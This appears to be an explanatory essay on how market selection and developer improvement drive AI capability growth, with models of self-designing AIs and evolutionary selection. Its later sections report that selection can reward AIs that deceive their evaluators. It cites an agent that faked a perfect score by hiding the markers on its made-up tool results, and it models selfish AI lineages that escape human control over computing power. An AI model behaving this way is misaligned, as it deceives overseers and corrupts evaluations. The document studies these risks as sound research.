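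## How much of the growth in machine ability comes from selection

For now, people decide how each new AI model will differ from the last, and customers choose which to use. The average ability of the AI in use can therefore rise in two ways. Users may switch to better models, which is selection, or each developer may improve its own line of models through design and investment.

Suppose two developers each have half the market, and their models score 60 and 80 on a test. A year later, both have released successors, and the second developer has gained customers.

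| Developer | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.3 |
| B | 80 | 0.5 | 90 | 0.7 |
| Average, weighted by share | 70 | | 84 | |

The average rises by 14 points. If only the market shares had changed and the models had stayed the same, the average would have risen from 70 to 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74, so selection contributed 4 points. The other 10 came from improvement, since each developer's model gained 10 points. The Price equation divides change in the same way, but with numbers of copies instead of market shares.

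Selection and improvement are harder to separate when the developer that gains customers also improves faster. If the successors had scored 65 and 95, the average would have risen by 16 points. The shift in shares would still account for 4 of these, and improvement at the old shares would account for 10. The remaining 2 arise only because developer B both improved more and gained share. The Price equation counts them as improvement, but they could reasonably be counted as selection if the new customers' money paid for the faster improvement.

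The result also depends on what counts as a variant. If each model counts separately, the models that scored 60 and 80 went out of use and two better ones replaced them, so selection accounts for all 14 points. But most customers never chose between the old and new models, because developers usually replace the old model in their own service. A developer's whole line of models is therefore a better unit for comparing the effect of the market with the effect of work inside companies.

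### Firms that survive and firms that improve

Economists made this distinction for companies long before AI. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that the future is too uncertain for any business owner to calculate the most profitable course of action. Firms that happen to make profits still survive, and those that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller chose the road for its petrol.

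Alchian applied the idea to wages. Suppose wages rise and every owner says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers for each machine now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine even though no firm has changed. He described this as the environment "adopting" the firms that suit it, as opposed to firms adapting by their own efforts.

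He thought real economies contain both. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and some innovate by accident because they copy badly. In his scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

This kind of selection rewards only being better than the competition. Alchian pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone runs slowly. Companies can also survive by luck. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company's long success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many companies started.

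The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how a successful way of working lasts or spreads. Richard Nelson and Winter addressed this in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which describes firms as bundles of routines, such as ways of hiring, setting prices and doing research. Routines last because staff keep doing what they did before, and they spread because profitable firms expand. Firms with disappointing profits search for better routines. An AI developer's training code, data and know-how fit this description of routines well.

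### Measuring the split in factories

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, compared attempts to measure the two parts for industries. Their preferred formula starts from an industry's average productivity, P, in which each plant's productivity, p, counts in proportion to its share, s. For plants that stay open, the change in the average is:

ΔP = Σ s Δp + Σ (p − P) Δs + Σ Δp Δs

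The first term is the improvement within plants, weighted by their old shares of business. The second is the shift of business towards plants that were already better than average. The third is the overlap between the two, which was the 2 points in the example of the AI developers.

Accounting for plants that open or close takes two more terms. Suppose developer A, which scores 60, closes, developer B stays at 80 with half the market, and a newcomer scoring 100 takes the other half. The average rises from 70 to 90. The newcomer adds 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15 points, and A's closure adds 0.5 × (70 − 60) = 5. None of the gain comes from an existing developer improving, although someone had to design the newcomer's model.

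Estimates from real industries vary widely. In the studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, from the United States, Taiwan, Colombia and Israel, improvement within plants accounted for 23% to 100% of productivity growth when researchers counted all inputs, and 79% to 120% when they measured output per worker or per hour. A figure above 100% means that business moved towards less productive plants, but improvement within plants more than made up for it.

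The share of productivity growth that comes from improvement within plants can also change over time in the same industry. Between 1977 and 1982, a period that ended in a severe slump, such improvement contributed nothing to productivity growth in American manufacturing. In the next five years it contributed 58%. The share was steadier in telephone equipment, at 78% and 86%, and productivity there rose quickly in both periods. Of these cases, telephone equipment is probably the closest to AI, since its technology was also changing fast.

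*Aggregate Productivity Growth* also reports that new plants displacing old ones accounted for most of the growth in the service industries it examined, and that this contribution is larger in comparisons over longer periods. Plants less than a year old had about 1% of the jobs in American manufacturing, while plants less than ten years old had 26%. Over ten or fifteen years, much of the progress in AI would also count as the contribution of newcomers, since OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. But Anthropic inherited know-how from OpenAI, where its founders had worked.

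### How fast ability is growing

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures their ability by *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, most of them in software. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and the second by about 10.

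Horizons on everyday work are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of around three hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can check, and real work is often messier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when an automatic check is used. The exact level of ability is uncertain, but it is rising quickly on both kinds of measure.

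Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability, C, the benchmark's difficulty, D, and a number, α, that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. On this scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

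These trends follow the best models, not the average model in use, which limits what selection by users can explain. The best model scores the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Users' choices can raise the next model's score only indirectly, by determining which companies have the money and staff to build it.

Selection among the leading models can raise even the average ability in use only a little. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. If every user of the tenth-best model switched to the best, the average among those users would rise by at most 0.2 units, or about four months of progress at the frontier. This could happen only once, because they would then have nothing better to switch to. People who use much weaker models have more to gain. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was about one unit below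 GPT-5, or nearly two years of progress. Selection could therefore raise the average ability in use a good deal while doing very little to improve the best models.

### Why the best models improve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better training algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he states that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out more than three years earlier.

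He also compared models by their pretraining loss, which is their error at predicting text before any later training, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability index combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
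| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but their abilities differed widely. The main reason is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which o1 and o3 learned to work through problems at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored lower than o1. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on a similar index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

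Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that repeated a training run of the same size a year later would reach an ability that had previously required six times as much computation. If it also doubled the size of the run, the combined gain would be twelvefold. Measured in doublings, algorithms would account for about 72% of that gain.

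The rate is higher for companies catching up with others. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, cites an older estimate of threefold a year for pretraining and calculates 16- to 60-fold a year for reaching abilities that earlier models already had. Followers can copy methods that have already worked and learn from the leader's outputs. This narrows the gaps between developers, leaving selection smaller differences to act on.

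Computing power still matters, because companies find better algorithms by running experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on computation also produces algorithmic progress. They derive from the steady growth of both computation and time horizons between 2019 and 2025 that horizons must grow in proportion to computation, so a slowdown in computation would slow the growth of horizons. Their result is compatible with Kaplan's figures, which cover the training of individual models and not all the experiments behind them. Kaplan calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

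AI itself is now also a cause of the growth in machine ability. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, but was very uncertain about the 80% figure. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

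Companies also select among ideas as they work. A small public example of this is the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers compete to train a language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. Contributors spent roughly 16 hours of work on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. They kept the ideas that worked and built on them, which is close to breeding, though they used judgement in choosing what to try. Some of the 10 points that developers A and B gained through improvement would come from this sort of trial and error, but nobody could say how many without records of the failures.

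### Rivalry and foresight

Companies pay for this research partly because they are competing. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to beat each other's time horizons while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning in Anthropic's IPO filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of its lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

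One of Anthropic's policies gives a rough idea of how strong this pressure is. According to Tech Trenches, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build the next one. It has asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic therefore seems willing to wait at least four times as long if its rivals must wait too. Other motives could explain part of the difference, since a company can ask for a strict law it does not expect to pass.

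Hendrycks treats this sort of pressure as selection, but most of it works through foresight. In Tierra, long programs became rare because they left fewer copies, with no foresight involved. AI companies spend money in advance because they expect to lose customers if they don't, so the threat of selection influences them even when hardly any selection takes place.

Reasoning models spread because rivals copied an idea that worked, and no leading company had to fail. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and by March 2025 Anthropic and Google had their own.

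Economic models of *creative destruction*, in which new products make old ones obsolete, combine the two processes. Foster and colleagues summarise one by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. A company that invents something better earns monopoly profits until the next invention ends them, and companies fund research in the hope of those profits. They may invest too much for society as a whole, because they ignore the profits they take from the previous leader, or too little, because later inventors learn from their work without paying. In this model, rivalry raises ability because companies expect to profit from better products, but that expectation depends on customers actually switching.

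Nobody knows how much a single company without rivals would have invested, but it might still have been a great deal, because the products are valuable. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. Rivalry probably explains the speed and secrecy of the work better than it explains why anyone does it. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that publishing the company's training figures will put it at some competitive disadvantage.

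### What users choose

If markets selected for intelligence, the most capable models would steadily gain users. Some users do buy a lot of capability. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, up 62% from September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. But these researchers were not spending their own money, and their work is unusually demanding.

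Users with less demanding work may prefer a cheaper model. Suppose one model passes 85% of the tasks on a coding test, and another passes 65% at a tenth of the cost.

Which of them a buyer should choose depends on how much a failure costs. Let an attempt cost 1 with the able model and 0.1 with the cheap one, and let each failure cost F. The expected cost per task is 1 + 0.15F with the able model and 0.1 + 0.35F with the cheap one, so they are equal when F = 4.5. If an attempt by the able model costs $1 and a failure wastes $10 of a programmer's time, the able model is cheaper overall, at $2.50 per task against $3.60. If a failure wastes only $1, the cheap model is cheaper overall, at $0.45 against $1.15. A market of such buyers would select for ability where mistakes are expensive and for low price elsewhere.

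Many buyers could use both models. If wrong answers are easy to spot, they can try the cheap model first and pass the 35% of tasks it fails to the able one. The average cost per task is then 0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45, and buyers solve at least as many tasks as with the able model alone. The cheap model would handle 74% of all attempts, while the able one would receive 78% of the money. The two models can therefore coexist for as long as the difference in price lasts.

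Usefulness can also differ from ability. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra was very intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That is one person's experience, but Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in benchmark scores. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their general capability and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. So a programmer and a photographer might reasonably choose different models of equal overall ability.

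People also choose manner over ability. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, saying it had relied too much on users' immediate feedback. When the company replaced GPT-4o with the much more capable GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the older model's warmth that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. Those users may have been a small minority, but they wanted a model that Ho and colleagues place about 0.9 units below GPT-5 at its highest setting.

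Shifts between companies are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had caught up with OpenAI's. This happened in the year when Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, so the company did not need to have its most capable model on sale to grow. Customers might have preferred its models for their coding ability, or for reasons unrelated to ability, such as the software around them.

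### How to tell whether selection is lowering ability

Average ability can rise even when selection works against it. Suppose that developers A and B improve from 60 and 80 to 70 and 90 as before, but A's cheaper model gains customers and the shares move from 0.5 each to 0.7 and 0.3. The average rises from 70 to 76, because improvement adds 10 points and the shift in shares takes away 4. Anyone who looked only at the average would see a 6-point gain and might credit the market with some of it.

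To detect this, researchers would need each model's share of use over time and a common scale of ability. They would also have to decide how to measure use. In the example of the two coding models, if everyone who had relied on the able one began to try the cheap one first, the average test score would fall from 85 to about 70 if weighted by attempts, but only to about 81 if weighted by spending. Foster and colleagues had the same difficulty with factories, where the result depended on whether researchers weighted plants by output or by employment. The users of the coding models would be solving as many tasks as before for less than half the money, so neither fall in the average score would mean that they were getting worse results.

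Tracking the same users over time would help separate switching from growth in the market. If millions of new users start with a free, weak model, the average ability of the models in use falls even though nobody has left a better one. Under selection against ability, people doing the same work as before would move to weaker models and accept worse results, and the developers of more capable models would then lose the money they need to continue. There is no sign so far of developers losing that money, as the best models have been improving faster.

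Selection might also act on traits other than ability. Researchers could test this by comparing models with about the same price and benchmark scores to see which gained users. If the more agreeable or faster models consistently gained, the market would be selecting for those traits. Developers who noticed would probably train for them too, and the traits could then spread through improvement as well as through changes in market share. Benchmarks would miss this unless they tested for flattery or speed. Developers already have most of the records needed for the comparison, because they can see which models their customers use and when they switch.

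## What mathematical models predict for AIs that design their successors

AI systems may come to design their own successors while people still decide which systems get computing power. Hendrycks argued, without a mathematical model, that selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a model, since evolutionary biology and economics both use many.

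Cowen wanted any such model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days, so AIs should evolve to please people. The second is that people can pay an AI by results, as they do with employees whose effort they cannot watch. These contracts also involve selection, because people would stop investing in the AIs if they stopped working altogether. In two models published in 2026, people decide which AIs get copied, but neither model includes contracts.

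### Fisher's theorem and its limits

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It links the rise in a population's average fitness to the variance of fitness, a measure of how widely its members differ. If every variant makes exact copies of itself, then from one generation to the next:

change in average fitness = variance of fitness / average fitness

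This is the Price equation with fitness itself as the trait and a transmission part of zero.

Suppose half the programs in a population leave one copy each and the other half leave two, so the average fitness is 1.5. Each program differs from the average by 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing the variance by the average gives the expected increase, about 0.17, so the next generation should average about 1.67. Counting the copies gives the same answer, because two-thirds of the new programs are of the better kind. The average then rises to 1.8 and keeps approaching 2, but it can never pass 2, because exact copying produces nothing better than the best variant present at the start.

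Fisher wrote that the increase in average fitness equals the variance in fitness, without dividing by the average. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) explains that this is right when fitness is a growth rate measured at an instant, but not when it is the number of copies per generation.

Variance cannot be negative, so under these conditions average fitness never falls. But Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, shows that this is guaranteed only in special cases, such as when each variant's fitness stays constant while the mix of variants changes. Otherwise, variance in fitness still changes the mix, but average fitness may not rise.

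Suppose some AI agents cooperate and others exploit everyone they meet. If a share p of the population are exploiters, a cooperator leaves 2 − 1.5p copies and an exploiter leaves 2.5 − 1.5p. Exploiters always leave more copies, so they spread, and the average number of copies, 2 − p, falls from almost 2 to almost 1 as they take over. When half the agents are exploiters, one round of selection would raise the average by about 0.04 if each type kept leaving the same number of copies, but the added exploiters lower that number by 0.125 for both types.

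Fisher expected something similar to be normal in nature. According to *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), he thought a worsening environment must usually cancel the gains from selection, mostly because competitors improve too. Populations cannot grow forever, so average fitness has to stay close to the level that keeps their size steady. An arms race can therefore improve every competitor's abilities without making any of them fitter.

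### When copies differ greatly from their parents

Fisher's theorem also depends on accurate copying. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* concludes that once a model includes random mutation and a limited population, the rise in fitness that the theorem predicts is "apparently more the exception than the rule". Large mutations can make selection favour a variant with lower fitness.

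Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates this with what biologists call survival of the flattest. Imagine a landscape in which each point is a design, similar designs lie close together, and height represents fitness. One design sits on a tall, narrow peak, so most changes to it are harmful. Another sits on a lower, broader hill, where changed versions still work fairly well. Once a population has settled around a peak, it multiplies in each generation by

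λ = f × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f is the height of the peak, d is the number of traits that can vary, and ν is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the peak's width.

One trait might be a tall peak of height 2, and another a broad hill of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide. If mutations are as large as the peak is wide, ν is 1 for the peak and 0.01 for the hill. In each generation, the peak's population then shrinks to 0.76 of its size, while the hill's grows by a factor of 1.36. After ten generations, the hill's population has increased about 300-fold relative to the peak's. If mutations are 100 times smaller, the peak's population grows by a factor of 1.98 per generation and easily outgrows the hill's. Harris cites experiments with RNA viruses, published in 2007, that support the prediction.

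Mutations in DNA are mostly small, but an AI that redesigns itself might produce a successor that has little in common with it, in which case the conditions for Fisher's theorem would not hold.

### A tree of possible programs

Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, therefore replaced the landscape with a branching tree:

1. Each point on the tree is a possible program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design.
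2. Each program designs its successors with fixed probabilities, which depend only on the program itself.
3. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and this amount is the program's fitness.
4. The successors design successors of their own, and the process never returns to an earlier program.

The number of different programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or do nothing useful.

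In this model, a program's long-run success depends on its lineage rather than its own fitness. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is twice as large as B's. After three, B's lineage is larger, at 2.25 to 2, and after 20 it is more than 1,000 times as large. Harris calls a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run its *lineage exponent*, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

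A program's lineage exponent can't be higher than its parent's, because the parent's lineage includes the program's own. Harris gives an example in which the original program has fitness 1 and every program designs a better and a worse successor equally often. Fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on, so the original program's two successors have fitness 0.5 and 1.5. Even if every later step is an improvement, descendants of the worse one never exceed 1, while descendants of the better one can approach 2. Every lineage that includes a step down in fitness eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

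Engineers have met the same problem. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by their lineages because an agent's own test score can be a poor guide to its potential for further improvement. Experimenters can estimate that potential only by building some of the agent's descendants, since they can't observe an infinite line of them.

### How fitness can fall for ever, and what prevents it

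In Harris's model, average fitness does not have to rise. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor receives half as much computing power as its parent, fitness falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and so on forever. Selection cannot stop this decline because each generation contains only one kind of program.

A capable AI might keep designing worse successors. Harris points out that a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards later success, as it was in one of the Avida populations. An AI can also misjudge its successors, especially if it cannot test them fully.

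Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some minimum chance, η, of producing a *locked copy* of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further locked copies.

Suppose the fitness ceiling is 2 and η is 10%. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95 in each generation. Programs that are still redesigning themselves have a fitness of at most 2, and at least a tenth of their successors are locked, so the unlocked population multiplies by at most 1.8. The locked copies therefore gain about 8% on the unlocked programs per generation, or about 55-fold over 50 generations. The same reasoning applies to locked copies with a fitness even closer to the ceiling.

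When the guarantee holds, almost the whole population ends up as locked copies, which design nothing new. Without a ceiling on fitness, the guarantee fails. With η at 10%, for example, programs with zero fitness can at times make up nearly 90% of the population, even though average fitness reaches higher and higher values.

A weaker condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself. Average fitness can then rise and fall forever, and Harris can guarantee only that its long-run average will be at least η times the ceiling, which is 0.2 in the example.

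Developers could probably meet the locking condition while they control the computers, because they can keep a model's file and run it again. The proof also relies on several simplifications:

- A program's fitness does not depend on which other programs are running, so the model leaves out exploiters and arms races.
- Lineages do not share code or ideas, although AI companies do.
- AIs do not change how they design successors in response to what people reward.
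- People keep control of the computing power.

The third simplification may matter most. An AI that can design its successors could probably also work out how people hand out computing power, and it might design successors to earn more of it.

### Fitness, intelligence and deception

Because fitness in Harris's model means computing power, evolution favours intelligence only if people give computing power to intelligent programs.

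Suppose one program solves 90 of 100 problems using ten computers, while another solves 60 using one. If people allocate computing power in proportion to problems solved, the first program is 1.5 times as fit as the second. If they allocate it in proportion to problems solved per computer, the second is almost seven times as fit as the first. Both rules are reasonable, but the second rule would favour programs that need little computing power, much as Tierra favoured short ones.

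People may also reward deception unintentionally. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real ability and the other by deceiving the people who judge it. The two parts vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing able successors. Under the same two conditions as before, both ability and deception rise to their highest reachable levels, because total fitness can reach its maximum only if both parts do.

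In an example with exact copying, real ability gives a program either 1 or 2 units of computing power, and deception adds either 0 or 0.5 units. The four combinations start in equal numbers.

| Program | Fitness | Share after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Less able, honest | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Less able, deceptive | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| More able, honest | 2 | 9.6% |
| More able, deceptive | 2.5 | 89.8% |

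Cowen's point that AIs will evolve to please people is therefore only partly reassuring, since a system can please people by being useful or just by seeming useful. The result also depends on deception gaining programs computing power on average. If people caught deceptive programs often enough, deception would lose them computing power instead, and by the same theorem selection would favour honesty.

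*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives some idea of how good the tests would have to be. Each simulated model had a set of "beliefs", each with a score on a safety test and a true value to the world. A belief counted as deceptive if it scored well but did harm. Models with higher test scores had more descendants. When scores had no relation to true value, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter to about 35%. No beliefs were deceptive when scores tracked true value perfectly. In the later versions, which included mutation, deception fell significantly only when the evaluators improved and the tests kept changing. Because the "beliefs" are pairs of random numbers, the simulation can show a tendency but cannot predict how common deception will be in real models.

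Harris suggests handing out computing power based on automatic tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This benefit is narrow, because a program that cheats on a test can be as harmful as one that deceives a person.

### How fast AIs could adapt

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), the financial economist Andrew Lo and his MIT colleague Chaoyi Zhao studied the speed of adaptation. In their model, every individual takes one of two actions, A or B. Only one action succeeds in each generation, and individuals who chose the other leave no offspring. If A succeeds 60% of the time, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose A. A lineage whose members all chose A would die out the first time B succeeded.

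At first A succeeds 40% of the time, and then the chance changes permanently to 60%. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao compared three ways in which the population could adapt:

- *Darwinian.* Behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population improves only as the well-adapted lineage spreads.
- *Lamarckian.* Individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. The name comes from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that offspring inherit abilities their parents acquired during life. Here, learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation.
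- *Agent-directed.* Each generation also creates new variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best one before learning begins.

The table shows the average number of generations until the growth lost through poor behaviour falls to a given fraction of its starting level.

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
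|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Unlike in the other two populations, adaptation in the Darwinian population depends on a rare lineage becoming common, which takes most of the time. That lineage gains about 8% on the others in each generation, so it needs about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. If nobody behaved in the new way at the start, the Darwinian population would never adapt, because the model leaves out mutation.

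With these numbers, Lamarckian adaptation is faster in the long run only if learning closes more than 7.8% of the gap per generation. When learning closed only 1%, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to cut the loss to 1%, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one.

Creating more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each extra one helps less. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, each variant adds 5% to the cost of a generation. The cheapest number of variants is then nine if a single variant can close the whole gap, five if it can close at most half, and three if it can close at most a fifth. If variants achieve almost nothing, creating none is cheapest. An agent that cares about cost would therefore search less on harder problems. A developer in a hurry would create many more variants, and Lo and Zhao give the example of the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran at once on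 the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

The comparison assumes that search and learning always move behaviour in the right direction and that the evaluator always recognises the best variant. It also fixes the rate of learning, so systems don't get better at improving themselves. That probably understates how fast self-designing AIs could adapt. The model does not include intelligence. Agent-directed adaptation brings a population to a fixed target sooner but does not take it further.

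### Adapting quickly to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent's score improves just as quickly, but the agent settles on the wrong behaviour, and creating more variants only gets it there sooner. They give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed its made-up tool results.

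In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because real success determines which AIs leave offspring, but this can take a very long time. If the right behaviour is to choose A 60% of the time and the evaluator aims for 55%, the correct lineage has an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. It would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

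AI systems may not get even this slow correction. If the same developers set the target and decide which systems to copy, a mistake in the target also determines which systems have descendants. Outside feedback, such as customers leaving or accidents that developers cannot ignore, would then have to correct the mistake in place of natural selection.

### When selection keeps AIs useful to people

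In his 1863 letter, Butler thought it reasonable to expect machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when that would be true.

In this companion model, each AI system either does something useful for people or uses all its resources to copy itself. Being useful takes a fraction c of the resources that would otherwise go into making copies. In some generations, a shared failure, such as a fault in the numbers or hardware that all copies in a lineage rely on, hits the whole lineage. People then restore some of the systems, and they restore useful ones more often if they can tell which those are.

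Selection can then favour a lineage that mixes the two behaviours, because its selfish systems multiply faster in normal generations and its useful ones are restored after failures. Suppose a failure occurs in 5% of generations, and that in a normal generation a selfish system leaves 1.5 copies and a useful one leaves 1.35. After a failure, people restore all the useful systems and none of the selfish ones. A wholly selfish lineage dies out at the first failure. In the long run, a wholly useful lineage grows by about 33% per generation, and one in which half the systems are useful grows by about 35%.

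If people only restore systems after failures and give them no rewards at other times, the fittest lineage has this share of useful systems:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a failure in each generation, s is how accurately people direct their help (from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement), and a is the AIs' own ability to recover divided by people's ability to restore them. The share is 0 if the formula gives less than 0, and 1 if it gives more than 1.

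| Accuracy of help (s) | AIs' own recovery (a) | Share of useful systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 31% |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 or more | 0 |

These figures use p = 0.05 and c = 0.1. Usefulness disappears if people judge correctly less than about 74% of the time, or if the AIs can recover on their own a little more than half as well as they can with human help. People can do better by also rewarding useful systems in normal times. If they judge correctly 90% of the time, rewards worth an eighth of a system's normal output are enough to make every system in the fittest lineage useful.

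Selection generally favours useful AIs only if help goes specifically to the systems that earned it. If useful AIs make people richer, and people then spend more on all AIs alike, selfish AIs gain as much as useful ones without giving anything up. Cowen's first idea leaves out this condition. People who copy the AIs that please them favour useful AIs only as far as they can tell them from those that are merely pleasing.

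### How the incentive to be useful can disappear

In the model, the evolution that makes AIs useful can also weaken the advantage of being useful. Lineages may invest in their own ability to recover, and once that becomes more productive than earning human help, selection abruptly stops favoring usefulness. The number of AIs may also grow until human help, spread over all of them, is worth little to each.

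People may also stop checking which AIs deserve help, because checking takes effort and, if everyone benefits equally from useful AIs, those who skip it do better. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited trait that spreads through births. That part of the model is weak, because a government or company could pay inspectors to check AIs without waiting for generations of births.

In the model, selection can also favour some usefulness but not enough for people to survive, because the remaining selfish systems do more harm as AI becomes more common. In 52% of 1,000 simulations that began identically and differed only in when failures happened, usefulness rose far enough within ten human generations to keep the human population growing. When the AIs could not recover at all without people, they could not drive the human population to zero, because a shrinking human population could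 restore fewer of them.

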